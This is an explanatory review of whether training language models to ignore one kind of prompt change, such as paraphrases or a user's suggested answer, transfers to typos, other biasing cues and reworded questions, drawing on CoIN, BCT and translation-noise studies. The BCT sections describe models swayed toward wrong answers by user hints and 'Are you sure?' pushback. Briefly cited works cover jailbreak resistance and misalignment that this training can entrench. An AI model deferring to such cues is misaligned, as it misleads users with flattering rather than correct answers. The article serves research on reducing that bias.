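# Whether training a language model to ignore one kind of prompt change makes it robust to others

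## What it means for trained invariance to transfer

Large language models often change their answer to a question when someone rewords it, lays it out differently or misspells a word. Developers can train a model to keep its answer the same under a chosen kind of change. But nobody can anticipate every kind of change users will make, so it matters whether this consistency transfers to kinds that the training left out.

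*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) formats items from COPA, a benchmark of everyday cause and effect, in eight different layouts. The example below loosely rewords one item and shows an imaginary model's answers beside it.

| Change | Prompt | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | I could not see the movie screen. Which cause is more likely? (A) A couple behind me was whispering. (B) A tall person was sitting in front of me. | Tall person |
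| Typo | I could not see the moive screen. Which cause is more likley? (same options) | Tall person |
| Synonym | I could not view the movie screen. Which cause is more probable? (same options) | Tall person |
| Paraphrase | Something kept me from seeing the movie screen. What probably explains it? (same options) | Tall person |
| New template | Exercise: finish the sentence with A or B. "I could not see the movie screen because..." (same options) | Whispering couple |
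| Reordered options | I could not see the movie screen. Which cause is more likely? (A) A tall person was sitting in front of me. (B) A couple behind me was whispering. | Whispering couple |

Each of the five alterations is a perturbation, a change to a prompt that should leave the right answer unchanged. A template is the fixed wording and layout that an example's content is inserted into. A model has prompt invariance for a set of variants if it gives the same answer to all of them. The imaginary model has it for the first four rows and loses it in the last two.

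A perturbation family is a group of perturbations made in the same way, and the boundaries between families are partly a matter of choice. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a software catalog of 68 perturbations, sorts them into 11 families and puts typos and synonyms together under word-level noise. *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested character changes and word substitutions as separate levels. If training on typos made a model robust to synonyms, that would therefore count as a success within one family under the first scheme and across two under the second. A claim of transfer means little unless the reader knows how far apart the families were.

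Deciding whether a change "should leave the right answer unchanged" also takes judgment. When Tran had a language model judge whether edited texts still meant the same as the originals, all the formatting edits passed, but only 74 percent of the word-level edits did. Some apparent failures of invariance may therefore occur because the edit changed the question. Other perturbations add content on purpose without changing the right answer. One example is a biasing cue, which is text that points toward a particular answer without being evidence for it, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B.

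Models react to such changes partly because they read tokens, which are chunks of text often shorter than a word. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that swapping two letters, as in "porblem", can split a familiar word into rare fragments. Reordering the options leaves every word whole. Because the two changes affect the tokens so differently, training a model to ignore one may not help it ignore the other.

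### Three ways to train for invariance

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes consistency training as teaching a model "to behave similarly across a set of related inputs". Some authors use the term only for methods that need no labeled answers. More broadly, it covers any method that trains a model to respond similarly to variants of the same prompt. There are three main ways to do this.

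The simplest way to train invariance changes only the data. The trainer writes each example in several variants, gives them all the same target answer, and fine-tunes the model with the standard cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to each token of the target. The model's answers to the variants come to agree because the variants share a target; the loss doesn't compare them directly. The target can come from the model instead of a human. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which takes the model's own response to a prompt without a biasing cue and uses it as the target for the same prompt with the cue.

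Another way to train invariance is to penalize differences between the model's output distributions on two variants of a prompt. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the penalty grows as these probabilities differ more between the variants. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, trained this way on synonyms, paraphrases and phrases that sound alike. The penalty can capture differences that don't show in the final answer. If a model favors the tall person at 95 percent in one wording and 55 percent in another, it gives the same answer both times, but the penalty is well above zero.

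The penalty can also apply to hidden states, the vectors that a model computes for each token at each layer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to produce similar vectors for a clean prompt and the same prompt with misleading text around it. Yan and colleagues draw together the hidden states of paraphrased instructions and push apart those of prompts that share an instruction but differ in content. Without the second step, a model could appear perfectly consistent by mapping every prompt to the same vector.

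One formula covers all three:

total loss = task loss + λ × D(f(x), f(x′))

Here x and x′ are two variants of one prompt, f picks out what to compare (output probabilities or hidden states), D measures how far apart the two are, and λ sets how much that distance counts. With λ at zero and both variants in the data, the formula reduces to plain training on varied prompts. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the second term in much the same general form and stress that agreement is a different thing from correctness. The task loss is there to keep the model from agreeing with itself on nonsense, and it can lose that contest. When Sadrieh and Štefánik raised λ from 1 to 100 for a small model, its average score fell from 0.51 to 0.35 and its score on the worst template from 0.36 to 0.11. (The score is Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures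 overlap with the reference answer.)

x′ ranges only over the variants the trainer produced, whatever the choice of f and D. The loss doesn't directly train robustness to any other family of variants, so any such robustness has to come from how the model generalizes.

### Four meanings of "unseen"

Papers in this field report results on "unseen" prompts, and the word covers at least four different tests.

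The easiest test of transfer uses new questions but keeps the templates and task from training. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) uses this kind of validation set, which a model could pass by learning each training template separately.

A harder test is whether the model also ignores new prompt changes of the same kind it was trained on, which is within-family transfer. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained a model on five or ten prompt templates for a dataset and then tested it on five others.

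Transfer can also be to a new family of prompt changes. Yan and colleagues trained on paraphrased instructions alone, then tested with misspelled words, substituted words, and random strings of ten letters and digits added to the end of the instruction. A gain on any of these would be cross-family transfer.

The last kind of transfer is to new tasks. Sadrieh and Štefánik trained on 48 datasets covering tasks like question answering and summarization, then tested on 11 datasets covering other kinds of task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

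Only the new-family test measures whether learning to ignore one kind of change helps with a different kind. Tests with new inputs or new templates still use the kind of change the model was trained on. A new task tests a different ability, and the model might fail at it even if every prompt were clean.

Studies often test new families of prompt changes and new tasks together, partly because it is convenient. Sadrieh and Štefánik reused a split of datasets that other researchers had designed for testing new tasks, and each dataset in that collection has its own templates, so a new task brings new wording. Researchers also combine the two because a method that works on new cues and new tasks at once is closer to what a deployed model needs. Chua and colleagues state that they measure both kinds of generalization simultaneously. They trained GPT-3.5 to resist one cue, a user's suggested answer,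 and tested it on eight other biases with questions from datasets absent from training.

A gain when both the family and the task change is good evidence of transfer, arguably better than a gain when only one changes. A failure is harder to interpret, because either change could have caused it. Chua and colleagues also tested the trained cue on new tasks, which makes it possible to partly separate the two effects. The rate of biased answers fell by 86 percent for the trained cue, against an average of 37 percent for the untrained biases. The tasks were new in both cases (though two of the biases needed tasks of their own), so most of the gap probably reflects the change of family.

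Yan and colleagues tested on tasks the model was trained on, so that task generalization would not confound the result. But their headline gain of 2.5 accuracy points is an average over four kinds of altered instruction, including paraphrase, the kind they used in training.

### The transfer ratio and the control run

Suppose training on family A raises accuracy on family B by nine points. Whether that is a lot depends on how much training directly on B would have raised it. The transfer ratio is the gain on B from training on A, divided by the gain on B from training on B. A ratio of 1 means that training on A helped as much as training on B, and a ratio of 0 means that it didn't help at all. The ratio can also depend on the direction of transfer. For example, training on typos might help with reordered options more than the reverse.

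An older, related measure comes from research on image classifiers. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) took a classifier's accuracy on images distorted by a method it had not trained against, and divided it by the accuracy that direct training against that method could reach. Because they divided accuracies rather than gains, an ordinary classifier with no defensive training still scored 14 out of 100 on average over six kinds of distortion. The transfer ratio divides gains, which removes this baseline score.

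Fine-tuning of almost any kind can also improve a model's score, because the model learns the expected answer format or gets more practice at the task. Removing this effect requires a control run with the same amount of fine-tuning but without the perturbations or the consistency objective. In the following invented example, family A is typos and family B is reordered options.

| Training | Accuracy on prompts with reordered options | Gain over the untrained model | Gain over the control run |
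|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | – | – |
| Control run, clean prompts only | 68 | 8 | – |
| Typos | 69 | 9 | 1 |
| Reordered options | 72 | 12 | 4 |

The transfer ratio is 1/4 after subtracting the control run. The raw ratio of 9/12, or 0.75, overstates transfer because eight of the nine points had nothing to do with typos.

Let a be the raw gain from training on A, b the raw gain from training on B, and c the gain of the control run. Whenever 0 < c < a < b, the corrected ratio (a − c)/(b − c) is less than a/b. Ratios computed without a control run therefore tend to overstate transfer, most of all where ordinary fine-tuning helps a lot.

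Sadrieh and Štefánik report that fine-tuning on a single template per dataset raised a small Llama model's average score on their tests from 0.05 to 0.48, mostly because the model did not follow the prompt format before fine-tuning. Training on many templates helped further. To check whether this further benefit came only from the extra training steps, they trained the single-template version for five passes over the data. This recovered about a fifth of the many-template gain on the worst template for the Llama model, and about a third for a small Qwen model.

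Chua and colleagues also ran a control in which they trained the model on its own answers to clean prompts, using the same number of tokens. They measured how much more often the model picks a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushes it toward that answer. Averaged over the biases not used in training, this rate was 43 percent at first, 38 after the control run and 27 after BCT, so 11 of the 16 points of improvement remain after subtracting the control's effect. For positional bias, where the model compares two texts and may change its verdict when they swap places, the figures were 51, 48 and 49, and BCT did no better than the control. When the prompt contained an argument for a wrong answer, the control run raised the rate from 67 to 72, while BCT lowered it to 59. Measured against the control, BCT's gain is therefore 13 points rather than 8. These figures supply only the numerator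 of a transfer ratio, since the denominator would require a separate training run on each of the other biases.

A control run can only measure the effect of what it leaves out. Yan and colleagues' control used the same training data as their method, including the paraphrases, and left out only the loss on hidden states. The 2.5 points are therefore the contribution of that loss and don't include any transfer from the varied data itself, which is already in the baseline. Hejabi and colleagues compared results on held-out templates with the untrained model, so we don't know how much of the difference came from plain fine-tuning.

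### Accuracy, agreement and the worst variant

So far "gain" has meant a gain in accuracy, but researchers use several measures of robustness, and one can improve without the others. Average accuracy over variants can hide changes in individual answers, because a perturbation breaks some answers and happens to fix others. Tran describes an edit that swaps easily confused words. It changed around fifty answers on each model tested, yet its net effect on accuracy was always close to zero.

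Agreement measures such changes directly. Hejabi and colleagues define it as the chance that a model gives the same label to two randomly chosen variants of a question, whether or not the label is right. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, their untrained model had 85 percent agreement but an F1 score, a measure of correctness that runs to 100, of only 11. After training, agreement rose to 87 percent and F1 fell to 10. A model that gave every question the same label would have perfect agreement. Training that pushed a model toward one label would therefore raise agreement on every family, trained or not, and the transfer ratio in agreement would be near 1 even if the model had gained no useful robustness. Sadrieh partly addresses this problem by measuring variation only on questions that the model gets right under at least one template.

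Worst-variant accuracy, usually the score on the worst template of a dataset, measures how badly a model can do, but it can also miss instability. For example, a model might answer two yes-or-no questions under two templates, getting only the first question right with the first template and only the second right with the second. Both templates score 50 percent, so the best and worst scores are the same even though the model contradicts itself on both questions. Similar cases are common. Sadrieh found that on average 54 percent of the spread across templates on individual questions disappears when only whole-template scores are compared, because the best template for one question is often a poor one for another. The worst score also depends on a single template, so one odd template can change it a lot.

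*Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 easy science questions in 32 configurations of wording, option order and number of worked examples, and found that accurate models could still be unstable across these configurations. A transfer ratio therefore needs a label naming its measure, and it is safest to look at agreement and accuracy together.

Whichever measure is used, a transfer ratio is unreliable for a family with little room for improvement. Suppose doubled spaces barely lower a model's accuracy, so that training on them raises it only from 80 to 81 percent. On a test of 600 questions, the sampling error of a single accuracy figure near 80 percent is about 1.6 points. Training on typos might then show a gain of 0, 1 or 2 points by luck alone, for a transfer ratio of 0, 1 or 2. Comparing the models on the same questions reduces this noise but does not remove it. The denominator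 can even be negative, which leaves the ratio with no sensible interpretation. In Sadrieh and Štefánik's experiments, the larger Llama model was already strong after training on one template, and mixing in all the templates lowered its worst-template score from 0.52 to 0.46.

Testing only mild perturbations can also systematically overstate transfer. Kang and colleagues describe an image classifier that was trained against one distortion and held up well against another, a kind of warping, at low strength. At high strength its accuracy collapsed, so the apparent transfer reflected how mild the early tests were. To correct for this, they averaged over six strengths for each distortion. Some families of text perturbation can also be tested at several strengths. For example, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* varies the share of altered words from 5 to 30 percent.

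### Three views of what the training teaches

There are three views about what such measurements should find. The first is that training against one family of prompt changes teaches a model a general habit of answering the question however it is asked, so transfer ratios should be high even between distant families. The second is that a model learns a separate correction for each kind of change, so ratios should stay near zero except between closely related families. The third is that transfer depends on the variety of the training mix, so training on one narrow family should teach a narrow correction, and robustness to untrained families should grow as the mix widens.

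## The case that models learn to ignore irrelevant changes in general

Suppose a trainer gives a model each question in ten wordings and penalizes it whenever its answers differ. The model could reduce the loss in two ways. It could learn a separate correction for each wording, so that "more probable" leads to the same answer as "more likely". Or it could learn to rely more on the question's meaning and less on its wording. Both solutions give the same answers to every training prompt, so the training data can't distinguish them. They differ only when a prompt changes in a new way, such as when a user misspells a word. A correction for "more probable" wouldn't help with the misspelling, but relying on meaning should help with any change that preserves the meaning.

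The case for general transfer is that training tends to make a model rely on meaning, because a single habit of answering by meaning is simpler than a separate correction for every new wording. Pretraining has already taught the model that words like "probable" and "likely" mean nearly the same thing. Fine-tuning changes a model comparatively little, so it should be easier to strengthen a computation that already exists than to build dozens of new ones.

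This argument is stronger for some training sets than for others. If the variants differ in many ways at once, meaning may be the only thing they have in common, so relying on it is the obvious solution. If they all differ in one small way, such as an added sentence that always begins "I think the answer is", the model can also easily learn to ignore only sentences that begin that way.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, point out that every consistency objective reaches its minimum when the model ignores the biasing cue. A model could do this narrowly, by recognizing the trained phrase and skipping it, or broadly, by giving less weight to any hint about the answer. The broad solution may require only a small change to the model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) traces several types of cue in multiple-choice questions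 to the same attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. These heads already exist after pretraining, and later training seems to change mainly when and how strongly the model uses them. The paper suggests that turning them down could therefore reduce several biases at once. This makes a broad solution plausible, but it doesn't show whether consistency training finds it.

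*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* also reports a side result that hints at a general habit of ignoring irrelevant changes. Accuracy on ordinary exam-style questions rose after the researchers trained hidden states to match, even though this training gave the models no correct answers to learn from. The researchers suggest that learning to ignore irrelevant facts may help a model focus on relevant ones. They also suggest that the training may simply have prepared the models for multiple-choice questions, which would not require a general habit.

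### A proof that consistency can isolate meaning

The best formal support for the argument comes from research on images. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, assume that two sets of hidden factors produce each image x. One set is its content, such as which object it shows, and the other is its style, such as the lighting. An altered copy x′ keeps the content and changes some of the style. A network g turns each image into a vector, and training minimizes

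average of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x))

The squared distance is zero when both versions of an image get the same vector. H is entropy, which grows as the vectors vary more across the set of images. Subtracting it penalizes a network that gives every image the same vector.

They prove that, with unlimited data, any smooth network that minimizes this expression produces vectors containing all of the content and none of the style. If the vectors depended on style, some pairs of images that differ only in style would get different vectors, and the squared distance would be above zero. If the vectors left out part of the content, the network could raise the entropy by including it, without increasing the distance. Contrastive losses, which pull matching pairs together and push other pairs apart, approximate this expression when there are many non-matching pairs.

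If prompts worked like these images, consistency training would teach a model to keep the meaning and drop the rest. The proof relies on idealized assumptions, such as that the hidden factors are continuous and that the image determines them exactly. The most important assumption here is that every style factor has some chance of changing in the training pairs. A factor that never changes counts as content, so the entropy term rewards the network for keeping it.

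The researchers tested this with rendered images of objects, measuring how well the networks' vectors predicted each factor on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. When they trained the networks on images with only the colors distorted, the score was 0.01 for background hue but still 0.61 for the object's position. When they cropped the images instead, which mostly disturbs position, the score was 0.09 for position and 1.00 for background hue. The networks had learned to ignore the kind of change they were trained on but kept information about the other.

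By analogy, the proof gives no reason to expect that training on paraphrases will make a model ignore typos, unless the paraphrases also vary whatever typos vary. However, most consistency training for language models has no entropy term. Without one, the consistency loss is the same whether the model keeps or drops a factor that never changed in training, so the outcome depends on which solution is easiest to learn. The proof therefore can't replace the argument that general invariance is easier to learn, which has to be tested by experiment.

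### From paraphrases to typos

The best experimental evidence for the general view comes from two 2024 studies, both on models that are now old: Contrastive Instruction Tuning (CoIN), by Yan and colleagues, and BCT, by Chua and colleagues. Studies from 2026 found weaker transfer. When Sadrieh and Štefánik re-tested CoIN, it mostly did no better than plain training on varied templates. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, BCT reduced the effect of untrained cues on one model but not, on average, on another.

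Yan and colleagues started with Alpaca, an early open model that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They drew about 52,000 examples from 25 datasets, each of which had ten handwritten instruction templates. Each example consisted of an instruction, an input (such as two sentences to compare) and an answer. They copied each example, changing only the instruction template, and deliberately added no typos or other noise.

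CoIN adds a contrastive loss to the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Let h be the hidden state of an example at its last token, h⁺ the hidden state of its paraphrased copy, and h⁻ that of an example with the same instruction but a different input and answer. The contrastive loss is

−log [ e^(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( e^(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(sim(h, h⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and the sum runs over the non-matching examples in the batch. The loss is low when the paraphrased copy is much closer to the original than the non-matching examples are. The constant τ, set to 0.05, makes the loss sensitive to small differences in similarity. For example, suppose the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 to the original and there is one non-matching example. The loss is 0.69 if that example's similarity is also 0.9, 0.13 if it is 0.8, and practically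 zero if it is 0.5.

The non-matching examples share an instruction with the original because examples from different tasks already have dissimilar hidden states, so pushing them apart teaches the model little. A weight keeps the contrastive loss at about the same size as the cross-entropy loss. Yan and colleagues describe the constant λ, which they set to 1,000, as an upper bound on this weight. (Their printed formula takes the larger of λ and the balancing ratio, which would make λ a lower bound.)

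They tested the model on ten datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, with six new instructions per dataset and up to 300 examples each. They changed only the instructions, using character changes, word substitutions, random strings, and paraphrases modeled on how speakers of six languages, such as Arabic and Korean, might phrase a request. The comparison model was tuned further in the ordinary way on the same data, including the paraphrases. In the table below, the gap is the difference in accuracy between clean and altered instructions.

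| Change to the instruction | Accuracy, ordinary tuning | Accuracy, CoIN | Gain | Gap, ordinary tuning | Gap, CoIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 69.2 | 71.1 | 1.9 | – | – |
| Character | 65.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Word | 63.1 | 67.5 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Sentence (random string) | 65.8 | 68.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Semantic (paraphrase) | 67.9 | 69.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

(The four gains on altered instructions average 3.2 points, somewhat more than the paper's headline figure of 2.5.)

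Accuracy rose even on clean instructions, so part of each gain has nothing to do with robustness. Measuring the gap in accuracy between clean and changed instructions removes that part. The gap shrank by about half for character changes, by two fifths for word changes and by a third for random strings, all of which were absent from training. For paraphrases, the one family in the training data, ordinary tuning had left a gap of only 1.3 points. It rose to 1.7, a difference too small to mean much.

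This is good evidence that CoIN taught the model about more than particular paraphrases. Yan and colleagues didn't train a model directly on typos, so we can't calculate a proper transfer ratio. But if direct training could at best have closed each gap completely, CoIN delivered at least half of the possible benefit for character changes, and smaller shares for the other two.

The effect also grew, up to a point, with λ, which sets how strongly training pushes the model to agree across paraphrases. As λ rose from 1 to 1,000, accuracy rose from 65.2 to 69.4 with character changes, such as misspellings, and from 63.0 to 67.5 with word changes. At a λ of 100 million, accuracy fell back to 65.0 and 64.1. Yan and colleagues chose λ using results on these same kinds of change, which inflates their headline numbers a little. The exact choice matters little, since a λ of 100 gave 68.6 and 65.9.

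The CoIN paper also plots the hidden states of 300 examples in two dimensions. After ordinary tuning, instructions with character and word changes formed their own clusters. After CoIN, they overlapped much more with the clean instructions, while paraphrased instructions stayed relatively far away. The kinds of changes that moved toward the clean instructions were the ones whose accuracy gaps shrank, as the general view would predict. The plot is only suggestive, because reducing hidden states to two dimensions distorts the distances between them.

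The gains varied by task, averaging 6.3 points for judging grammar and 5.4 for judging whether two sentences mean the same, but under 2 for sentiment and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With character changes, the score on MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs, rose from 52.1 to 72.4 percent, which accounts for about 2 of the 3.8 points gained on average with those changes. Yan and colleagues think the contrastive loss directly helps with such tasks because it teaches the model to group texts by meaning. A broader set of tasks might therefore have shown less benefit.

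The gaps may also have narrowed because the model learned to rely less on instructions. CoIN pulls together the hidden states of examples that have the same input and answer but different instructions, and pushes apart those of examples that have the same instruction but different inputs and answers. The contrastive loss would therefore be lowest if the hidden states contained no information about the instruction. Only the cross-entropy loss trains the model to use the instruction, and its effect may be weak on familiar tasks. For example, the training data included about 2,700 examples from MRPC, which may be enough for the model to recognize the task from the sentence pair alone.

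Because the tests used familiar tasks and changed only the instructions, a model that partly ignored its instructions would have looked robust. It can't have ignored them completely, because word changes still left a gap of 3.6 points. But the model may have relied on the input in some cases where it seemed to rely on the instruction's meaning. Testing it on tasks that it can't identify without reading the instruction would help to separate these explanations.

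### From one biasing cue to eight others

CoIN trained models on paraphrases, which differ in many ways at once. BCT is a harder test of the view that models learn to ignore irrelevant changes in general, because Chua and colleagues trained on a single cue, and a model should easily be able to learn to ignore that cue alone.

Each training example paired a question containing a user's suggested answer with the response that GPT-3.5 had given without the suggestion. The questions came from three groups of datasets. The researchers picked the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes correct, and the model couldn't succeed by always rejecting the suggestion.

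The training set had 10,000 such pairs, half with reasoning and half with a direct answer. Another 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples helped preserve the model's general abilities. The researchers varied the cue by using 64 paraphrases written by GPT-4, adding a negated version ("I don't think the answer is..."), and changing its position in the prompt. They averaged results over eight fine-tuning runs each for BCT and the control, which used clean prompts.

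The biased reasoning rate measures how far a cue sways the model. GPT-3.5 gave the relevant wrong answer 12.5 percent of the time without a cue and 35.5 percent of the time when a user suggested it, for a rate of 23 percentage points. After BCT, it gave that answer 15.6 percent of the time with the suggestion, for a rate of 3 points. The ratio of the rate after training to the rate before is 0.14, which corresponds to the 86 percent reduction mentioned earlier.

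Two of the tests have no chance baseline to subtract, so the rate is how often the model changes its answer. In one, a user asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, and in the other, two texts swap places.

The table lists all the ratios, and lower is better. The last column is the BCT ratio divided by the control ratio, which shows what BCT achieved beyond ordinary fine-tuning.

| What pushes the model toward a wrong answer | Rate before training (%) | Ratio after control run | Ratio after BCT | BCT relative to control |
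|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Earlier example shows the same question with a wrong label | 36 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Black squares mark correct answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
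| Good bets always pay off in the examples, then one doesn't | 34 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Wrong answer planted in the model's own earlier turn | 33 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 1.08 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Two texts to compare swap places | 51 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Average of the eight untrained biases | 43 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

BCT's average ratio of 0.63 on untrained biases corresponds to a 37 percent reduction. Relative to the control, the average reduction is about 28 percent. Correcting for the control makes the most difference for the black squares, where it lowers the reduction from 59 percent to 38 percent.

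For the trained cue, the reduction relative to the control is 81 percent. If direct training on each of the other biases would have worked equally well, the average transfer ratio would be 28/81, or about a third. This is a rough guess, since nobody ran the direct training, but a third is well above zero and well below the high ratios that a fully general habit would produce.

Chua and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in which biases improved. If the model had only learned to ignore phrases like the trained one, it should improve most when the prompt contains text that endorses an answer. The mislabeled example fits this, with a ratio of 0.29. The planted earlier answer also endorses an option, yet it improved much less, with a ratio of 0.74. The black squares don't endorse an answer in words, but their ratio is 0.41. Chua and colleagues find this result interesting because picking up a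 false pattern from examples is plausibly a different process from deferring to a user. It is probably the study's best evidence for a general habit, although much of the improvement also appears in the control run.

The wording of the tests might explain part of the transfer. Several prompts include an instruction not to rely on the cue. For instance, the prompt with the mislabeled example includes an instruction to ignore incorrect labels. BCT may have made GPT-3.5 better at following such instructions. But the black squares and the "Are you sure?" question come with no such instruction, and the model improved more than the control on both.

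BCT nearly failed on the last two biases in the table. Chua and colleagues suggest that an argument for a wrong answer leads the model to copy flawed reasoning steps, whereas most of the other cues probably anchor it to a particular option. They also suggest that when two texts swap places, the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore.

Both explanations are plausible, and both count against the strong form of the general view. They imply that BCT taught the model to disregard pointers toward an answer, which is a good deal narrower than teaching it to rely on meaning. The order of two texts is just as irrelevant to their quality as a user's hunch is to the right answer, so a model that had learned to go by meaning should have improved on both. (The order test also used a different task, judging which of two AI responses was better, so the change of task may share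 the blame.)

Chua and colleagues also trained a version of the model with only one phrasing of the suggested answer. Its average ratio on the untrained biases was 0.80, compared with 0.63 for the model trained on varied phrasings and 0.88 for the control. That is a 9 percent reduction from the control instead of 28 percent, so about two thirds of the transfer beyond the control depended on variety in how the cue appeared. We would expect this if models learn the easiest way to satisfy the objective, because recognizing one fixed sentence is easy. But we would also expect it if the transfer came entirely from variety in the training data, so this comparison can't decide between the two views.

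The number of training examples mattered much less. In another run, only 2,000 of the 100,000 training examples were prompts with a cue, instead of 10,000. The average ratio on untrained biases was 0.66, nearly as good as in the main experiment. This fits the idea that fine-tuning adjusts something the model can already do, since learning many separate corrections from scratch would presumably take more data.

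The training's effect also carried over from direct answers to step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers put cues only in training examples with direct answers, then tested the model while it reasoned step by step, the average ratio on untrained biases was 0.70. They infer that similar mechanisms probably underlie biased answers and biased reasoning. This is generalization across response formats, but every test still involved some influence pulling the model toward a wrong answer or away from a right one.

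Chua and colleagues therefore tried changes that don't favor any answer. They had GPT-4 rewrite each of 600 questions in ten ways, using slang, typos, different styles and irrelevant context, and checked by hand that the correct answer stayed the same. They measured the entropy of the model's ten answers to each question, which is zero if all ten agree. Seven answers of A, two of B and one of C would give 1.16 bits.

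Training GPT-3.5 with BCT to disregard a user's suggestion made it more resistant to most of the other biases, but no more consistent when someone reworded the question. Its inconsistency averaged 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after BCT, the same as after the control run. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so there was room to improve.

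## The case that each kind of perturbation is learned separately

A network trained to read words with scrambled letters can cope by ignoring letter order and looking only at which letters each word contains. This method works for every scrambled word, and the training objective rewards nothing beyond it. But it doesn't help when a typist hits the wrong key. It may even hurt, because it discards the order of the remaining letters, which is a good clue to the intended word.

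Those who think models normally learn each kind of perturbation separately argue that perturbations damage prompts in different ways, so the simplest fix differs for each. A model can handle typos by mapping common misspellings back to the intended words, new templates by learning where the question starts, and reordered options by no longer favoring the first one.

This view allows for transfer wherever the same repair works for two perturbations. Transfer can be lopsided if one repair covers everything that another does and more. It can also be negative if the repair discards information that the model needs elsewhere. The view risks becoming circular, since its supporters could explain any successful transfer by saying that the two perturbations needed the same repair. We can test it only where we can tell in advance what the repair is likely to be.

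### Noise in machine translation

The classic evidence comes from translation systems that predate large language models. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained a network to translate TED talks into English. The network built its representation of each word from the word's letters. They trained separate copies on text with five kinds of noise. Three kinds scrambled letters by swapping two neighbors ("noise" becomes "nosie"), shuffling all but the first and last ("nisoe"), or shuffling the whole word ("iones"). The fourth imitated keyboard typos by replacing one letter with an adjacent key ("noide"). The fifth used people's real misspellings and other errors. For French, these came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history and covered about 40 percent of the words.

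The table gives the French results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation. Every training set had the same number of sentences, so the network trained on clean text serves as a control.

| Trained on | Clean text | Swapped letters | Shuffled middle | Full scramble | Keyboard typos | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.5 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
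| Swapped letters | 39.0 | 42.6 | 33.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Shuffled middle | 42.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 18.2 |
| Full scramble | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.1 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |

Direct training worked very well. Training on keyboard typos, for example, raised the score on keyboard typos from 8.3 to 38.9, almost the level of clean text, but it did not improve the score on human errors, which went from 17.4 to 16.9. Transfer can be measured in six directions among full scrambling, keyboard typos and human errors. In French, all six transfer ratios are slightly negative, from −0.02 to −0.17, and in German and Czech, none is above 0.03.

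Transfer between full scrambles and the two milder kinds was strong in only one direction. Training on full scrambles gave transfer ratios of about 0.9 for both milder kinds, but training on the milder kinds gave ratios of 0.03 and 0.04 for full scrambles. We would expect this if the network learned a separate fix for each kind. A network that ignores letter order altogether can read any scrambled word, but one trained on the milder kinds can keep relying on the first and last letters, which a full scramble moves.

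Belinkov and Bisk also examined the network's weights to see how it had learned to handle noise. The network processes each word through 1,000 filters, each of which computes a weighted combination of six letters in a row. After training on full scrambles, the weights within each filter were nearly equal, so the filters roughly averaged the letters and ignored their order. After training on keyboard typos or human errors, the weights varied much more. The network trained on scrambles had therefore learned something close to the narrow solution, which explains its worst result, a score of 3.1 on keyboard typos, compared with 8.3 for the network trained without noise.

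To test the effect of invariance to scrambling alone, the researchers built another network that averages the letters of each word. It can't tell a scrambled word from a clean one, so it scored 34.3 in French on both clean and scrambled text, about eight points below the original design's score on clean text. It also did worse than the original design on keyboard typos, where it scored 4.3, and on human errors, where it scored 12.6. Perfect invariance to one kind of noise did not protect the network against the others.

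Training on two kinds of noise didn't produce general robustness either. A network trained on both full scrambles and keyboard typos scored about 39 on scrambles and about 38 on typos, nearly as well as networks trained on only one of them, but it scored only 18.7 on human errors.

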